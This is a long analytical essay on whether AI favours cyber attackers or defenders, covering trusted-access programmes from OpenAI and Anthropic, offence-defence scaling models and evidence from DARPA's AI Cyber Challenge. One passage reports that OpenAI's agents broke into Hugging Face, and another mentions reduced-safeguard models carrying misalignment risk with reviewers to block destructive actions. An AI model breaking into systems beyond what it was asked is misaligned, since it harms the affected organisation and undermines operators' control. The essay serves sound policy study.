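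The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he says he has yet to see a data series showing that guns, germs or hacking let small groups do more and more damage. He also worries that planning around very unlikely disasters leads to bad policy. The lack of a trend wouldn't refute Bostrom, since a black ball could come as a surprise. But it means Bostrom is asking people to consider an enormous loss of privacy because of a risk that nobody can measure.

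### Who decides

Somebody has to decide who gets a restricted tool, and Buterin objects that the people in charge may themselves be the danger. Bostrom concedes much of this. He accepts that surveillance could help despots survive rebellions, and that a system a government built but left switched off would still be "turnkey totalitarianism". Secrecy causes a similar problem. In the late 1970s, the American magazine *The Progressive* published hydrogen bomb secrets despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, argued that letting a few experts declare subjects off-limits helped the nuclear establishment carry on as usual.

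Supporters of restriction answer that controlling a few capabilities is very different from controlling everybody. Bostrom suggests starting with background checks in some laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine. Hendrycks and colleagues reject the idea of a single American project to build superintelligence because they expect China to sabotage or attack it rather than accept permanent inferiority. Under their plan, a hospital could still download models below the danger threshold, and a virologist could apply to use the restricted ones.

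Targeted controls are a good answer for AI virologists, because the capability is narrow and few people need their own copy. They are a weaker answer for chips, because an authority that can switch chips off can stop any work that runs on them. Targeted controls also somewhat weaken Bostrom's argument for watching everyone. He warns that they protect against only some "black balls", his term for technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them, and perhaps only for a time. A short list of controls will probably miss the next black ball if it could come from any field, but if a short list is enough, his argument gives no reason to watch everyone.

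### A verdict on light regulation with defence

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare four strategies for governing AI and list about 400 research questions about them. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, and they want governments to build the means to halt advanced AI development and eventually to use them. The ratings below are their own judgements of how much of each risk a strategy leaves:

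| Strategy | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

(The sabotage strategy is close to that of Hendrycks and colleagues, who expect rival states to hold each other back by threatening each other's AI projects.)

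Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about whether defensive acceleration could make light regulation of AI safe. Light regulation is roughly the arrangement that existed when they wrote, in which the American government mostly left AI companies alone. Defences would have to work against every kind of weapon of mass destruction, and they expect biological weapons to be much easier to build than to stop. Threats of retaliation wouldn't deter suicidal attackers. They call it reckless to rely on defence alone, though they accept that it might avert some of the risks and that strong controls on the supplies for dangerous technologies would improve its chances.

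Some proponents of restricting access are asking how to avoid extinction, and a strategy for that fails if it leaves even one field undefended. Someone who wants to protect hospitals from extortion could agree with them about pathogens and still want every hospital to have tools for repairing its software.

They also doubt that having many AI developers would spread power, because AI may make wealth very unequal anyway and people could still seize power through extortion. Even so, they rate the danger of a lasting bad regime lower under light regulation than under a US national project, and no higher than under the halt they prefer.

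## The case for giving defenders access first

Hendrycks and colleagues want to restrict dangerous tools so that governments have time to build defences. Supporters of giving vetted defenders first access to the strongest tools expect dangerous capabilities to spread anyway, so they think restriction can do little more than delay that spread.

### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, made this argument in 2025 in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues that terrorists could use AI to cause a catastrophe, but she doubts that a lasting ban on access could work, because matching any particular level of performance gets much cheaper once somebody has reached it, even though training the world's best model gets more expensive every year. A task that needed a world-class computing cluster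 can often run on a good gaming laptop just a couple of years later.

A government that wants to control only the most advanced models can watch a few enormous data centres. If it wants to stop people from using AI to hack a power grid, it has to watch more machines each year. Toner compares this to a world where atomic bombs need less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to investigate anyone with a large plot of land, because soil naturally contains traces of uranium.

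Toner calls the time available for preparation an adaptation buffer. It starts when people can clearly foresee what attackers will be able to do, and ends when the capability is widely available. Better forecasting or a delay in public release therefore lengthens the buffer. Toner supports some delay for this reason, including the usual lag of months or years before an open model matches the best private ones. She wants governments to use the time for preparations such as training infrastructure operators, planning for recovery from large cyberattacks, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment, and much of this work doesn't involve AI.

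Whether the buffer is long enough depends on what needs repairing. Suppose defenders get a tool 18 months before criminals do. That is plenty of time for a browser company that can find a flaw and deliver the repair in two months, but not for a water company that needs three years to replace its control equipment. Toner concedes that some buffers may be too short, and that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. She also doesn't expect the approach to protect people from an AI that escapes human control.

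### Adaptation and differential access

Toner's proposal is a version of what *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls societal adaptation, which means reducing the harm expected from a capability without changing how far it has spread. Suppose 10,000 criminals have a program that tricks hospital staff into revealing their passwords. Taking the program away from half of them would be restriction, while giving the staff physical sign-in keys, so that a stolen password is useless, would be adaptation. The paper recommends adaptation alongside existing controls, because controls block good uses as well as bad ones and get harder to maintain as more developers build advanced AI.

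*Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino and colleagues, 2025), a report for AI developers from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), applies similar reasoning to hacking. It proposes "differential access", which means controlling who gets AI hacking capabilities so that defenders gain more from them than attackers. Developers would promote lower-risk capabilities as widely as possible, distribute medium-risk ones under control with priority for certain defenders, and withhold the most dangerous ones by default. A company could therefore give away a program that spots common coding mistakes while restricting one that writes working attack code.

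### Inside a trusted-access programme

OpenAI introduced a programme of this kind, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. It is now part of a larger product called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red. The rules below were current in late November 2026.

Applicants start by telling OpenAI who they are and what defensive work they want to do. Businesses can apply for either tier, and governments have their own form. Individuals must be at least 18 and can apply only for Blue. OpenAI considers the risk, the intended use and how much the applicant could improve security for others. Paying for a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

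OpenAI also requires individuals to have a paid plan, pass an identity check and use a physical security key. The key prevents someone from taking over an account with only a stolen password. Checking someone's purpose is harder than checking their identity, so OpenAI relies on the application, legal promises and monitoring afterwards. Users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they can't pass their access on to customers.

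A vetted user then gets fewer refusals. Ordinary users of OpenAI's models face two barriers: a separate system screens requests about hacking, and the model itself refuses some of those that get through. When OpenAI launched the two tiers in August, Blue removed the screening and Red added models trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack:

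| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, with public safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber with Red access | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Red access | 95.0% |

One request was for a Mac program that would decrypt Chrome's cookies without triggering the system's permission prompts, and only GPT-5.6-Cyber supplied it. Blue access is therefore almost useless for writing attacks, even when a defender has a good reason to write one. This is OpenAI's own test, and it leaves out the ordinary review and repair work that the company recommends Blue for.

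Once an organisation is approved, its administrators choose which staff or projects get the extra access, and the more permissive behaviour must still be switched on for each request. OpenAI also wants to see what these users do. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026), its permissive models may come with limits for customers who want the company to keep no record of their requests. The most powerful model, GPT-6 Cyber, accepts requests only from internet addresses that the customer has registered. Monitoring helps catch misuse, but it could also show OpenAI its customers' unrepaired flaws, which some banks and foreign governments may not want to share.

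OpenAI widens access as it learns from each release. When GPT-6 Cyber came out on 5 November 2026, CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that only selected Red customers would have it at first and that the rest would get it over the following weeks. On the same day, OpenAI opened the older GPT-5.6-Cyber to all Red customers. At the end of November, GPT-6 Cyber still required separate approval.

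### Three designs

Anthropic started with a much smaller group, giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The launch partners in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

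Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that the project was adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. 9to5Mac (2026), citing the Financial Times, named Samsung and NATO among them. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners with such wide reach is a sensible way to fill a small number of places, since one repair by such a partner can protect everyone who installs it, but it excludes nearly every small organisation.

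| | Project Glasswing, June 2026 | Trusted Access for Cyber, April 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Intended users | About 200 organisations | Thousands of individuals, hundreds of teams and vetted government bodies | Selected Daybreak Red organisations |
| Basis for admission | Damage that an attack on the partner's software could do, plus security requirements | Identity checks, with further checks for higher tiers | Red approval, then separate approval for this model |
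| Model | Claude Mythos Preview | Ordinary models with fewer refusals; GPT-5.4-Cyber for the highest tiers | A model OpenAI rates "Critical" for hacking, up from "High" for its predecessor |
| Planned expansion | More partners, then general release with strong safeguards | More defenders, including small infrastructure operators | All Red customers |

### How wide the circle should be

In late April, OpenAI opened its programme to vetted agencies at every level of American government. Gold (2026), in the CNN report *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*, contrasted this with Anthropic's view that a slower approach is needed. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, told CNN that help shouldn't be reserved for the "Fortune 50", and that OpenAI shouldn't be the only one deciding who gets its tools.

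Another of Baker's arguments for moving quickly is that attackers can already do real harm with mid-tier models, as she says in Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026). If so, withholding the best models from defenders leaves them worse off against attacks that are already happening. But criminals might still gain a lot from the best models if they got them too.

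Anthropic and OpenAI disagree less than their statements suggest. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. Its 200 partners are at most 0.2% of that number. In June it said that it was working towards general release, but that as far as it knew, no developer had safeguards that were strong and precise enough. OpenAI also gave its strongest hacking model to a small group first. The main difference is that, in the meantime, OpenAI lets many people apply for weaker levels of access, while Anthropic chose partners whose software matters most.

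In both cases, a company decides who gets access. Baker's remark seems inconsistent with OpenAI's rules, under which the company reviews applications and can turn down paying customers. Trusted access may protect people from misuse, but it does little to address concerns about depending on a few AI companies.

### The defenders left outside

Supporters of broad access object that vetting favours organisations that already have money and security teams. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, points out that large companies depend on open-source projects that have no corporate defence budget. The companies get a head start, while independent maintainers have to deal with the flaws that other people's tools discover. Large companies can also offer services in return for access that a volunteer maintainer can't. Microsoft, for example, is using its security team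 to protect OpenAI's models and infrastructure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new Trusted Access program gives Microsoft its most capable models*.

Skilled individuals can't apply for Red. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing TechCrunch, reports complaints from security researchers that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Jaya Baloo, an executive at the security company Aisle, argues in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* that limiting access can widen the gap between well-resourced organisations and everyone else.

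Foreign defenders also have less certain access. OpenAI's plan refers to "the US and its allies", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies*, and in June 2026 a US export-control order suspended access to two of Anthropic's newer models.

The companies can reply that people don't need access to benefit from it. If Google repairs Chrome, a clinic with no access to Daybreak gets the repair in its next update. OpenAI had given free security scans to over 1,000 open-source projects by April, and it later announced a $1 billion initiative to support people in the programme who protect power grids and water systems. It also lets approved security companies build its models into their own products. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* gives Cloudflare and Cisco as examples. A small hospital could buy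 such a product without passing vetting itself.

This works well for the hospital, which probably has nobody who could use a specialised hacking model anyway. Money is also an obstacle. OpenAI's search for flaws in Linux, the free operating system, reportedly cost $1.2 million. Members of the IAPS team complain in Lawfare that neither company has a concrete strategy for turning access into working defences where organisations need them most. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* argues that government is best placed to help with deployment and knows more about threats than the developers do.

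The reply is much weaker for an independent maintainer who has the skill to use the model and lacks only permission. It also doesn't work for a defender who needs access during an attack, as Hugging Face reportedly did. The national security publication War on the Rocks published a proposal for emergency admission after a major incident, but it covers federal agencies, infrastructure operators and cleared contractors, so a company like Hugging Face might still have to wait.

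### Every user is a possible leak

Supporters of restriction worry that a vetted employee in one of these programmes could misuse the model, or that an intruder could take over the employee's account. Suppose each organisation independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of such an incident in a year. The chance of at least one incident that year is then about 5% with 50 organisations, 18% with 200, and over 99% with 5,000. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, but even careful vetting can't keep the total risk low if the programme becomes large enough.

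The harm from a leak depends on what is taken. A provider can close a stolen account but can't recover stolen weights. The thief keeps any attack methods the model has already produced, but many software attacks stop working once people install patches. Someone could also train a rival model on the model's answers, a practice called distillation, and CNA reports that OpenAI has seen groups attempt it. A hosted service with good monitoring is therefore a reasonable compromise for hacking tools. It is less reassuring for biology, since no update can make a dangerous virus harmless.

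Most supporters of restriction would give some people access. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, would relax safeguards for vetted virologists, so they disagree with OpenAI partly about how many people should get access and how much those people should be allowed to do.

Vetting also can't stop an honest customer's AI from doing something the customer never asked for. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks from misalignment as well as misuse. It advises customers to keep these models away from sensitive systems and the open internet, and to use an automatic reviewer that can block destructive actions. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company trained GPT-6 Cyber on a simulation of the incident, according to The Vanguard USA's account of reporting by CyberScoop.

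### How to tell whether a programme works

The companies mostly publish how many flaws their models find. Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones by June, but Anthropic says the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and repairing them. Finding a flaw doesn't make anyone safer until somebody repairs it, and in the meantime a thief could steal the report.

A better measure is the share of those flaws that people have fixed by the time the public can get an equally capable model. If vetted users find 10,000 flaws, software makers write fixes for 6,000, and most users install 3,000 of those fixes in time, the share is 30%. Outsiders would need consistent records to calculate this. When GPT-6 Cyber came out, CNA reported that Mozilla had begun releasing fixes for the Firefox flaws it had found, while The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, said all the flaws OpenAI announced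 had been fixed.

Companies could answer the complaint about fairness by publishing approval rates and waiting times by country and size of organisation. They should also report how many small organisations repaired something, since an unused account doesn't make a water company safer. They could answer the worry about leaks by reporting how many approved accounts they closed for misuse and how long they took to detect each case.

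Publicly available models are also getting better at finding flaws, which could explain good results on these measures. To test this, researchers could compare software inside a programme with similar software outside it. If maintainers outside the programme repair serious flaws just as quickly, the programme is adding little.

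## When equal access helps the defender more

If Toner is right that restrictions only buy time, criminals and maintainers will eventually have equally capable tools, and broad access would make this happen sooner. Whether people end up safer depends on which side gains more from the tools, and that can change as the tools improve.

### Attackers first, defenders later

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the balance can change as both sides invest more, so a single fixed ratio doesn't describe it. If $3 million of attack is just enough to overcome $1 million of defence, it doesn't follow that $6 million is just enough to overcome $2 million. If a country can afford a wall along only half its border, invaders can go around it. With twice the money the country can close the border, so the second half of the wall is worth far more than the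 first. France had fortified only part of its eastern border when Germany invaded in the Second World War, and Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have defended itself notably better if both sides had spent twice as much.

They therefore treat the attacker's expected success as a function of both budgets, keep the ratio between the budgets fixed, and ask what happens as both grow. For hacking, they measure success in zero-days, which are flaws that the attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. In their simplest model, a program has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, both at random. The attacker can then expect to hold this many zero-days:

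A × (N − D) / N

Suppose a program has 10 flaws. If each side finds one, the attacker can expect to have 0.9 zero-days, meaning flaws the defender hasn't found. That number rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, then falls to zero if each finds all ten. The two sides seldom find the same flaws when both search a little, so the defender misses nearly everything the attacker finds, but with enough searching the defender finds almost all of it too. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, and they get the same pattern for armies trying to break through a defended line.

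The early part of the curve fits an older argument by Eric Rescorla, who claimed that attackers are unlikely to rediscover a flaw that a defender has found, so searching for flaws does little to disarm them. In the example, the defender's search eliminates an average of 0.1 of the attacker's zero-days when each side finds one flaw, and 8.1 when each finds nine. Rescorla's argument could therefore hold when people search slowly by hand but fail when very good automated tools are available.

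Some kinds of conflict never reach the second stage. Suppose each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping the missile it is aimed at. If the attacker launches 10 missiles and the defender launches 10 interceptors, two missiles get through on average. With 100 of each, 20 get through. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever launch enough interceptors to block every path, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. If they are right, adding equal numbers of missiles and interceptors would favour the attacker at any scale.

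### A program with 100 flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that a flaw is no use to attackers once the defender has found it. In practice somebody also has to repair it, and users have to install the repair. A small constructed model shows how much this matters. A program has 100 flaws, and each side searches with the same effort, x. Each side finds any given flaw with probability

p = 1 − e^(−x)

and the two searches are independent. The defender repairs a share f of the flaws it finds before anyone can use them. An attacker can use a flaw if it has found the flaw and the defender hasn't both found and repaired it, so the expected number of usable flaws is

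100p(1 − fp)

| Effort by each side (x) | Share of flaws each side finds (p) | Usable flaws if f = 100% | If f = 90% | If f = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 8.6 | 8.7 | 9.1 |
| 0.7 | 50% | 25.0 | 27.5 | 37.7 |
| 3 | 95% | 4.7 | 13.8 | 49.9 |
| No limit | 100% | 0 | 10 | 50 |

If the defender repairs every flaw it finds, the number of flaws the attacker can use rises and then falls with effort, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. If the defender repairs only half of the flaws it finds, better tools help the attacker at every level of effort.

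The slope of the formula is proportional to 1 − 2fp, so the number of usable flaws peaks at p = 1/(2f) and then falls. Since p can't exceed 1, the number can fall only if f is greater than one half. To see why, suppose both sides already find nearly everything. With a little more effort, the attacker finds some new flaws, and the defender has left a share 1 − f of them open. With the same effort, the defender finds some flaws that the attacker already held and repairs a share f of them. The total falls only if f is larger than 1 − f.

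Passing one half is a weak result for the defender, because it only means that things stop getting worse at some point. To end up with fewer usable flaws than before the tools improved, the defender needs 100(1 − f) to be smaller than the starting number, and this works out as

f > 1 / (1 + p₀)

where p₀ is the share of flaws that each side found at the start. If each side used to find 10% of the flaws, the defender has to repair about 91% of what it finds. If each used to find half, 67% is enough. Software that people have barely searched therefore has the most to lose from a tool that everyone gets at once.

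*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) also treats repair as the bottleneck. Using public data from Anthropic's and Mozilla's work on Firefox, it argues that AI makes candidate flaws easy to find and that maintainers' time to review and release repairs becomes the scarce resource. How many flaws defenders repair in time has to be measured, but the time available can be very short. Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, cite a report of a hacker who used hundreds of AI agents against recently disclosed flaws in PaperCut software. The agents achieved their first real break-in in under four hours, and the campaign compromised at least 440 systems.

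### The same flaws, or a head start

The constructed model assumes that the two searches are independent, but two people who run the same scanner may get similar lists. If both sides find exactly the same flaws, the number left usable is 100p(1 − f). With perfect repair, that number is zero at every level of effort. With f = 50% and x = 0.7, it is 25.2, compared with 37.7 for independent searches. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that highly optimised tools might overlap more than human searchers do, which would help the defender. This is a reason to give maintainers the same tool that attackers will use, since it shows them which flaws to repair first. But overlap can't make up for poor repair. At x = 3 and f = 50%, attackers still have 47.5 usable flaws.

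A head start also helps the defender. Suppose the defender has searched with an effort of 3 by the time the attacker has reached 0.7. With perfect repair, the attacker has 2.5 usable flaws instead of 25. With f = 50%, it has 26.4 instead of 37.7, and further searching by the defender can't bring the number below 25.2. If the defender uses some of the extra time for repairs and this raises f to 80%, the number falls to 12.1.

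Defenders get the best head start by looking for flaws before software is released. Ee and colleagues argue that even if AI eventually favours cyber defence, speed is a problem in the near term, because patching released software takes weeks or months at best. A developer who finds a flaw before release can correct the code without any hospital or water company having to install a patch. Searching before release doesn't protect the enormous amount of software already in use.

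### When new code keeps adding flaws

The models so far cover one round of searching in a program that never changes. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that the long run would decisively favour defence if defenders could find a large majority of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appeared.

Repairs also have to keep pace with new flaws. If a program gains 20 flaws a year and its maintainers can repair 15, the backlog grows by five a year, however good their scanner is. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models organisations this way, with repair queues of limited capacity. It adds that an overloaded team gets worse at sorting urgent flaws from trivial ones, so the backlog does more damage than its size suggests.

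In another model of this kind, by Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, AI multiplies the speed of everything by four: new flaws, attacks and repairs. The typical backlog stays the same, but successful attacks rise from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. If defenders don't speed up, the figure is 13.23. (The starting figure is hard to square with the model's own inputs, since five new flaws and at most 2.5 repairs should leave at least 2.5 for attackers, but the fourfold rise doesn't depend on it.)

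This apparently bad result for equal access depends heavily on the assumption that flaws arrive four times as fast. Attackers exploit the same share of flaws as before, but there are more flaws. If AI sped up attacks and repairs but not the arrival of new flaws, the defenders in this example would go from repairing half as many flaws as arrive to being able to repair twice as many. Successful attacks should then fall sharply. A company could lose this gain if it used AI to write code much faster without checking it any better.

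Cosandal and colleagues find another way equal improvement can go wrong. In their main model, attackers who exploit a flaw attract others, so their number can grow exponentially until somebody repairs the flaw. The average number of attacks per flaw stays finite only if the defender's discovery rate and spare repair capacity (repairs minus new flaws) both exceed the attackers' growth rate.

Some invented rates show how this can fail:

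| Rate per month | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| New attackers drawn in by each attacker | 3 | 6 |
| Attackers leaving | 2 | 2 |
| Growth of attackers | 1 | 4 |
| Discovery by the defender | 1.5 | 3 |
| Spare repair capacity, with one new flaw arriving | 3 − 1 = 2 | 6 − 1 = 5 |

AI has doubled recruitment, discovery and repair, but attackers leave no faster than before, so their growth has quadrupled. Discovery fails to keep up, though repair does. Cosandal and colleagues show that a defender with a fixed budget does best when the discovery rate equals the spare repair capacity. A defender with 10 units to divide and four new flaws arriving would put three into discovery and seven into repair.

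The average is infinite in the model because rare flaws go unrepaired for so long that a huge number of attackers gather. It can't be literally true, since the world has a finite number of attackers. In a second version of the model, attackers lose interest over time, and the average stays finite.

### Does the attacker need only one success?

Many people think this way of counting favors defenders too much because, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) puts it, an attacking agent needs only one overlooked case, while the defender has to secure every possible path.

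For a single program in the constructed model, an effort of 3 with perfect repair leaves the attacker with only 4.7 usable flaws on average, but a 99% chance of having at least one. This chance falls to 49% at an effort of 5 and to 9% at an effort of 7. If the defender repairs 99% of the flaws it finds, there is a 63% chance that at least one is still open even after both sides have found every flaw. Anyone whose safety depends on a program having no usable flaws is therefore at risk with or without AI.

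*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments for each side from earlier work. One argument for the attacker is that attackers need only one success, and one for the defender is that attackers must get through all the defences. Both can be true, because attackers can choose among many routes but usually have to complete several steps on the one they choose. Someone who wants to steal from a bank might have to break into an employee's computer, get hold of a more powerful account, reach the payment system, and move the money before anyone notices.

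Suppose a bank has four barriers, each of which independently stops half of all attempts. One attempt in 16 succeeds, so an attacker who can retry without penalty has a 72% chance of getting in at least once in 20 attempts. Now suppose the bank notices half of the failed attempts and permanently shuts the attacker out when it does. The attacker's chance falls to about 12%. Most of the protection in this example comes from detection, because it keeps the attacker from retrying until an attempt succeeds.

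Layers of defense protect much less if one flaw opens several of them, for example because they all run on the same operating system. AI could also make the attacker's steps faster and harder to detect. Lohn concludes that the field is too varied to say in general which side AI will help.

### Conditions that favour defence

Garfinkel and Dafoe list four properties that are together enough to produce their pattern:

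- Full coverage of a weak point by the defender makes an attack there nearly useless.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every weak point.
- With less investment, the attacker can find gaps.
- An attack fails overall if it fails at every point, and does real damage if it succeeds at even one.

The first property fails to hold when repair is poor, since a flaw the defender has found but not repaired is still open. The second can fail if new flaws keep appearing. Equal tools therefore favour defence when the number of weaknesses is finite, repair is cheap and fast, and the defender controls the system.

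Control matters because it lets a defender do things that an attacker with the same AI can't. Lohn's list of defensive advantages includes choosing how the network is laid out, observing what happens on it, and recovering after a successful attack. A browser company has a lot of control, but a clinic with an old scanner has very little, because only the manufacturer can change the scanner's software. Biology often meets these conditions even less well, since nobody can update human bodies the way Google updates Chrome.

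*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) comes close to testing what happens when attackers and defenders have equal tools and repairs aren't slow. It put AI agents into attack-and-defence contests in which both sides worked on the same targets at the same time. When a defence counted as successful only if the defender also kept the service running, there was no statistically significant difference between attackers' success at getting in and defenders' success. This doesn't prove that the sides were equal, but it counts against the view that attackers have a large built-in advantage in all circumstances. As the paper acknowledges, the contests leave out the long patching delays of real organisations.

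Equal access also doesn't guarantee equal use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that there are no standard methods for assuring the quality of AI tools, which makes them hard for defenders to adopt where reliability is essential. Attackers don't need that assurance. A criminal can use a tool that crashes one target in 10, but a hospital can't run it on the machines that keep patients alive. The hospital may therefore have the same scanner as the criminal but a much smaller x.

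### Can one field make up for another?

Even if software meets these conditions, other fields may not. The cryptographer Wei Dai objected to Buterin's programme for this reason. Rob Wiblin, putting the objection to Buterin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, said that AI will speed up research in every direction, and that a single field where attackers have the advantage could destabilise the world or cause human extinction.

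Buterin replied that defence-dominant fields can compensate for an offence-dominant one. Cannons made castles obsolete, but he thinks it's unclear whether physical warfare as a whole favours attackers more than it did 1,000 years ago. He also said that fixing cybersecurity would rule out every scenario in which a superintelligence destroys humanity by hacking.

The hacking example works because some plans need success in more than one field. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of breaking into a laboratory's computers and a 30% chance of turning what it finds there into a weapon. If the plan requires both steps and the two chances are independent, it succeeds 0.3% of the time. If better security cuts the first chance to 0.1%, the plan becomes 10 times less likely to succeed, even without better defences against the weapon.

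But suppose the attacker can do equal damage by either route. If it tries both, its chance of at least one success is 30.7%, and the same improvement in computer security reduces this only to 30.1%. An attacker who has a choice will take the biological route, and computer security doesn't help people who are already infected.

Defence in one field can also compensate for losses in another if those losses are limited and recoverable. A country that saves billions because hackers can no longer extort its hospitals could spend the money on cleaning up after other attacks. This doesn't work if one successful attack kills most of the population. Nuclear weapons are hard to reconcile with Buterin's claim about physical warfare, because the threat of retaliation has been countries' main protection against them, and better walls or body armour have been irrelevant. Such threats don't deter the people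 Bostrom worries about.

Strong defence in some fields therefore can't make up for weak defence in another if an attacker can choose the weakest field, do irreversible damage there, and succeed without beating the defences in the strong ones. Wei Dai's argument holds if even one such field exists, so Buterin's position depends on there being none, or on people restricting access in any that exist. He told Wiblin he was open to slowing down specific sectors if necessary. He also accepted that the transition could be rough even if technology eventually ends up fairly good for defence, because sudden advances break defences that relied on older assumptions.

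## What the evidence from cybersecurity shows

When software attackers and defenders have equal tools, whether this helps the defenders depends largely on the share of flaws that defenders repair in time. Since 2025, several companies and one government agency have published figures that give a rough idea of this share. It is high when people look for flaws in software they own, and very low when they report the flaws they find to volunteers.

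### A competition with planted flaws

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to see whether AI systems could find and repair flaws without human help. The organisers planted most of the flaws, so they knew how many there were. In the final, seven teams' systems spent about 143 hours searching real open-source programs, including curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for AI models. Several systems broke down, and nobody could step in to fix them.

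According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams' AI systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws in the final and repaired 43, taking an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37% and repaired 25%. DARPA puts the cost at about $152 per task, but a task could be as small as judging whether one bug report was valid. The teams spent $359,000 altogether, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw repaired. One good system would have cost less, since the teams often solved the same problems.

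The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these and 11 patches. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, who had the competition's database, count 25 flaws and 12 patches. (Some of them work at Georgia Tech, which supplied members of the winning team.)

A patch can pass every automatic check and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave two simple AI repair agents the planted flaws and inputs that triggered them. They checked automatically that each patched program still worked and no longer crashed, and then two people reviewed the patches by hand. They found that 38% of one agent's patches and 46% of the other's passed the automatic checks but were wrong. Some patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause, for example by limiting how many times a faulty loop could run. Another gave the edges of images the wrong colours. In the competition itself,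 84% of the winning team's patches were correct, but two other teams got fewer than a third right. The two simple agents used a model from early 2025, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but a maintainer who can't tell which patches are wrong still has to read all of them.

DARPA arranged for all seven systems to become open source, so the competition is also a small trial of broad access. By March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive, the teams had used their systems to find 83 more flaws in over 30 projects, including Android and Linux. Outsiders would find the systems harder to use, partly because of the hardware. Zhang and colleagues note that they ran on large clusters of rented servers at a cost of hundreds of dollars per challenge, while a small team needs something that runs cheaply on one machine. Only one team deployed an open model that it had adapted. Nearly all the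 systems relied on commercial AI models, so most versions still need access to an AI company's service, although the rest of the software is free to download.

### Owners who repair their own code

Google has used similar methods on its Chrome browser. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that the Chrome security team fixed 1,072 security bugs in two releases, more than in the previous 23 combined. One bug the team found this year had been in the code for over 13 years. When somebody reports a bug, AI agents propose several fixes, another agent picks the best, and others write tests. A developer then reviews the result. Triage, repair, testing and release take one to two days in all.

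The companies publish very uneven figures about their other programmes. The Hacker News (2026) reports what OpenAI's scanner, Codex Security, flagged in a month of testing, and Google DeepMind (2025) gives the number of fixes its CodeMender contributed to open-source projects. Anthropic published results from Mozilla's search of Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview, and from business customers who used a weaker public model on their own code.

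| Programme | Flaws flagged | Confirmed | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome 149 and 150 | Not given | 1,072 | 1,072 |
| Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview | Not given | 271 | 271 |
| Claude Security, first three weeks | Not given | Not given | Over 2,100 |
| Codex Security, 30 days | 11,353 critical or high-severity | Not given | Not given |
| CodeMender, six months to October 2025 | Not given | Not given | 72 |

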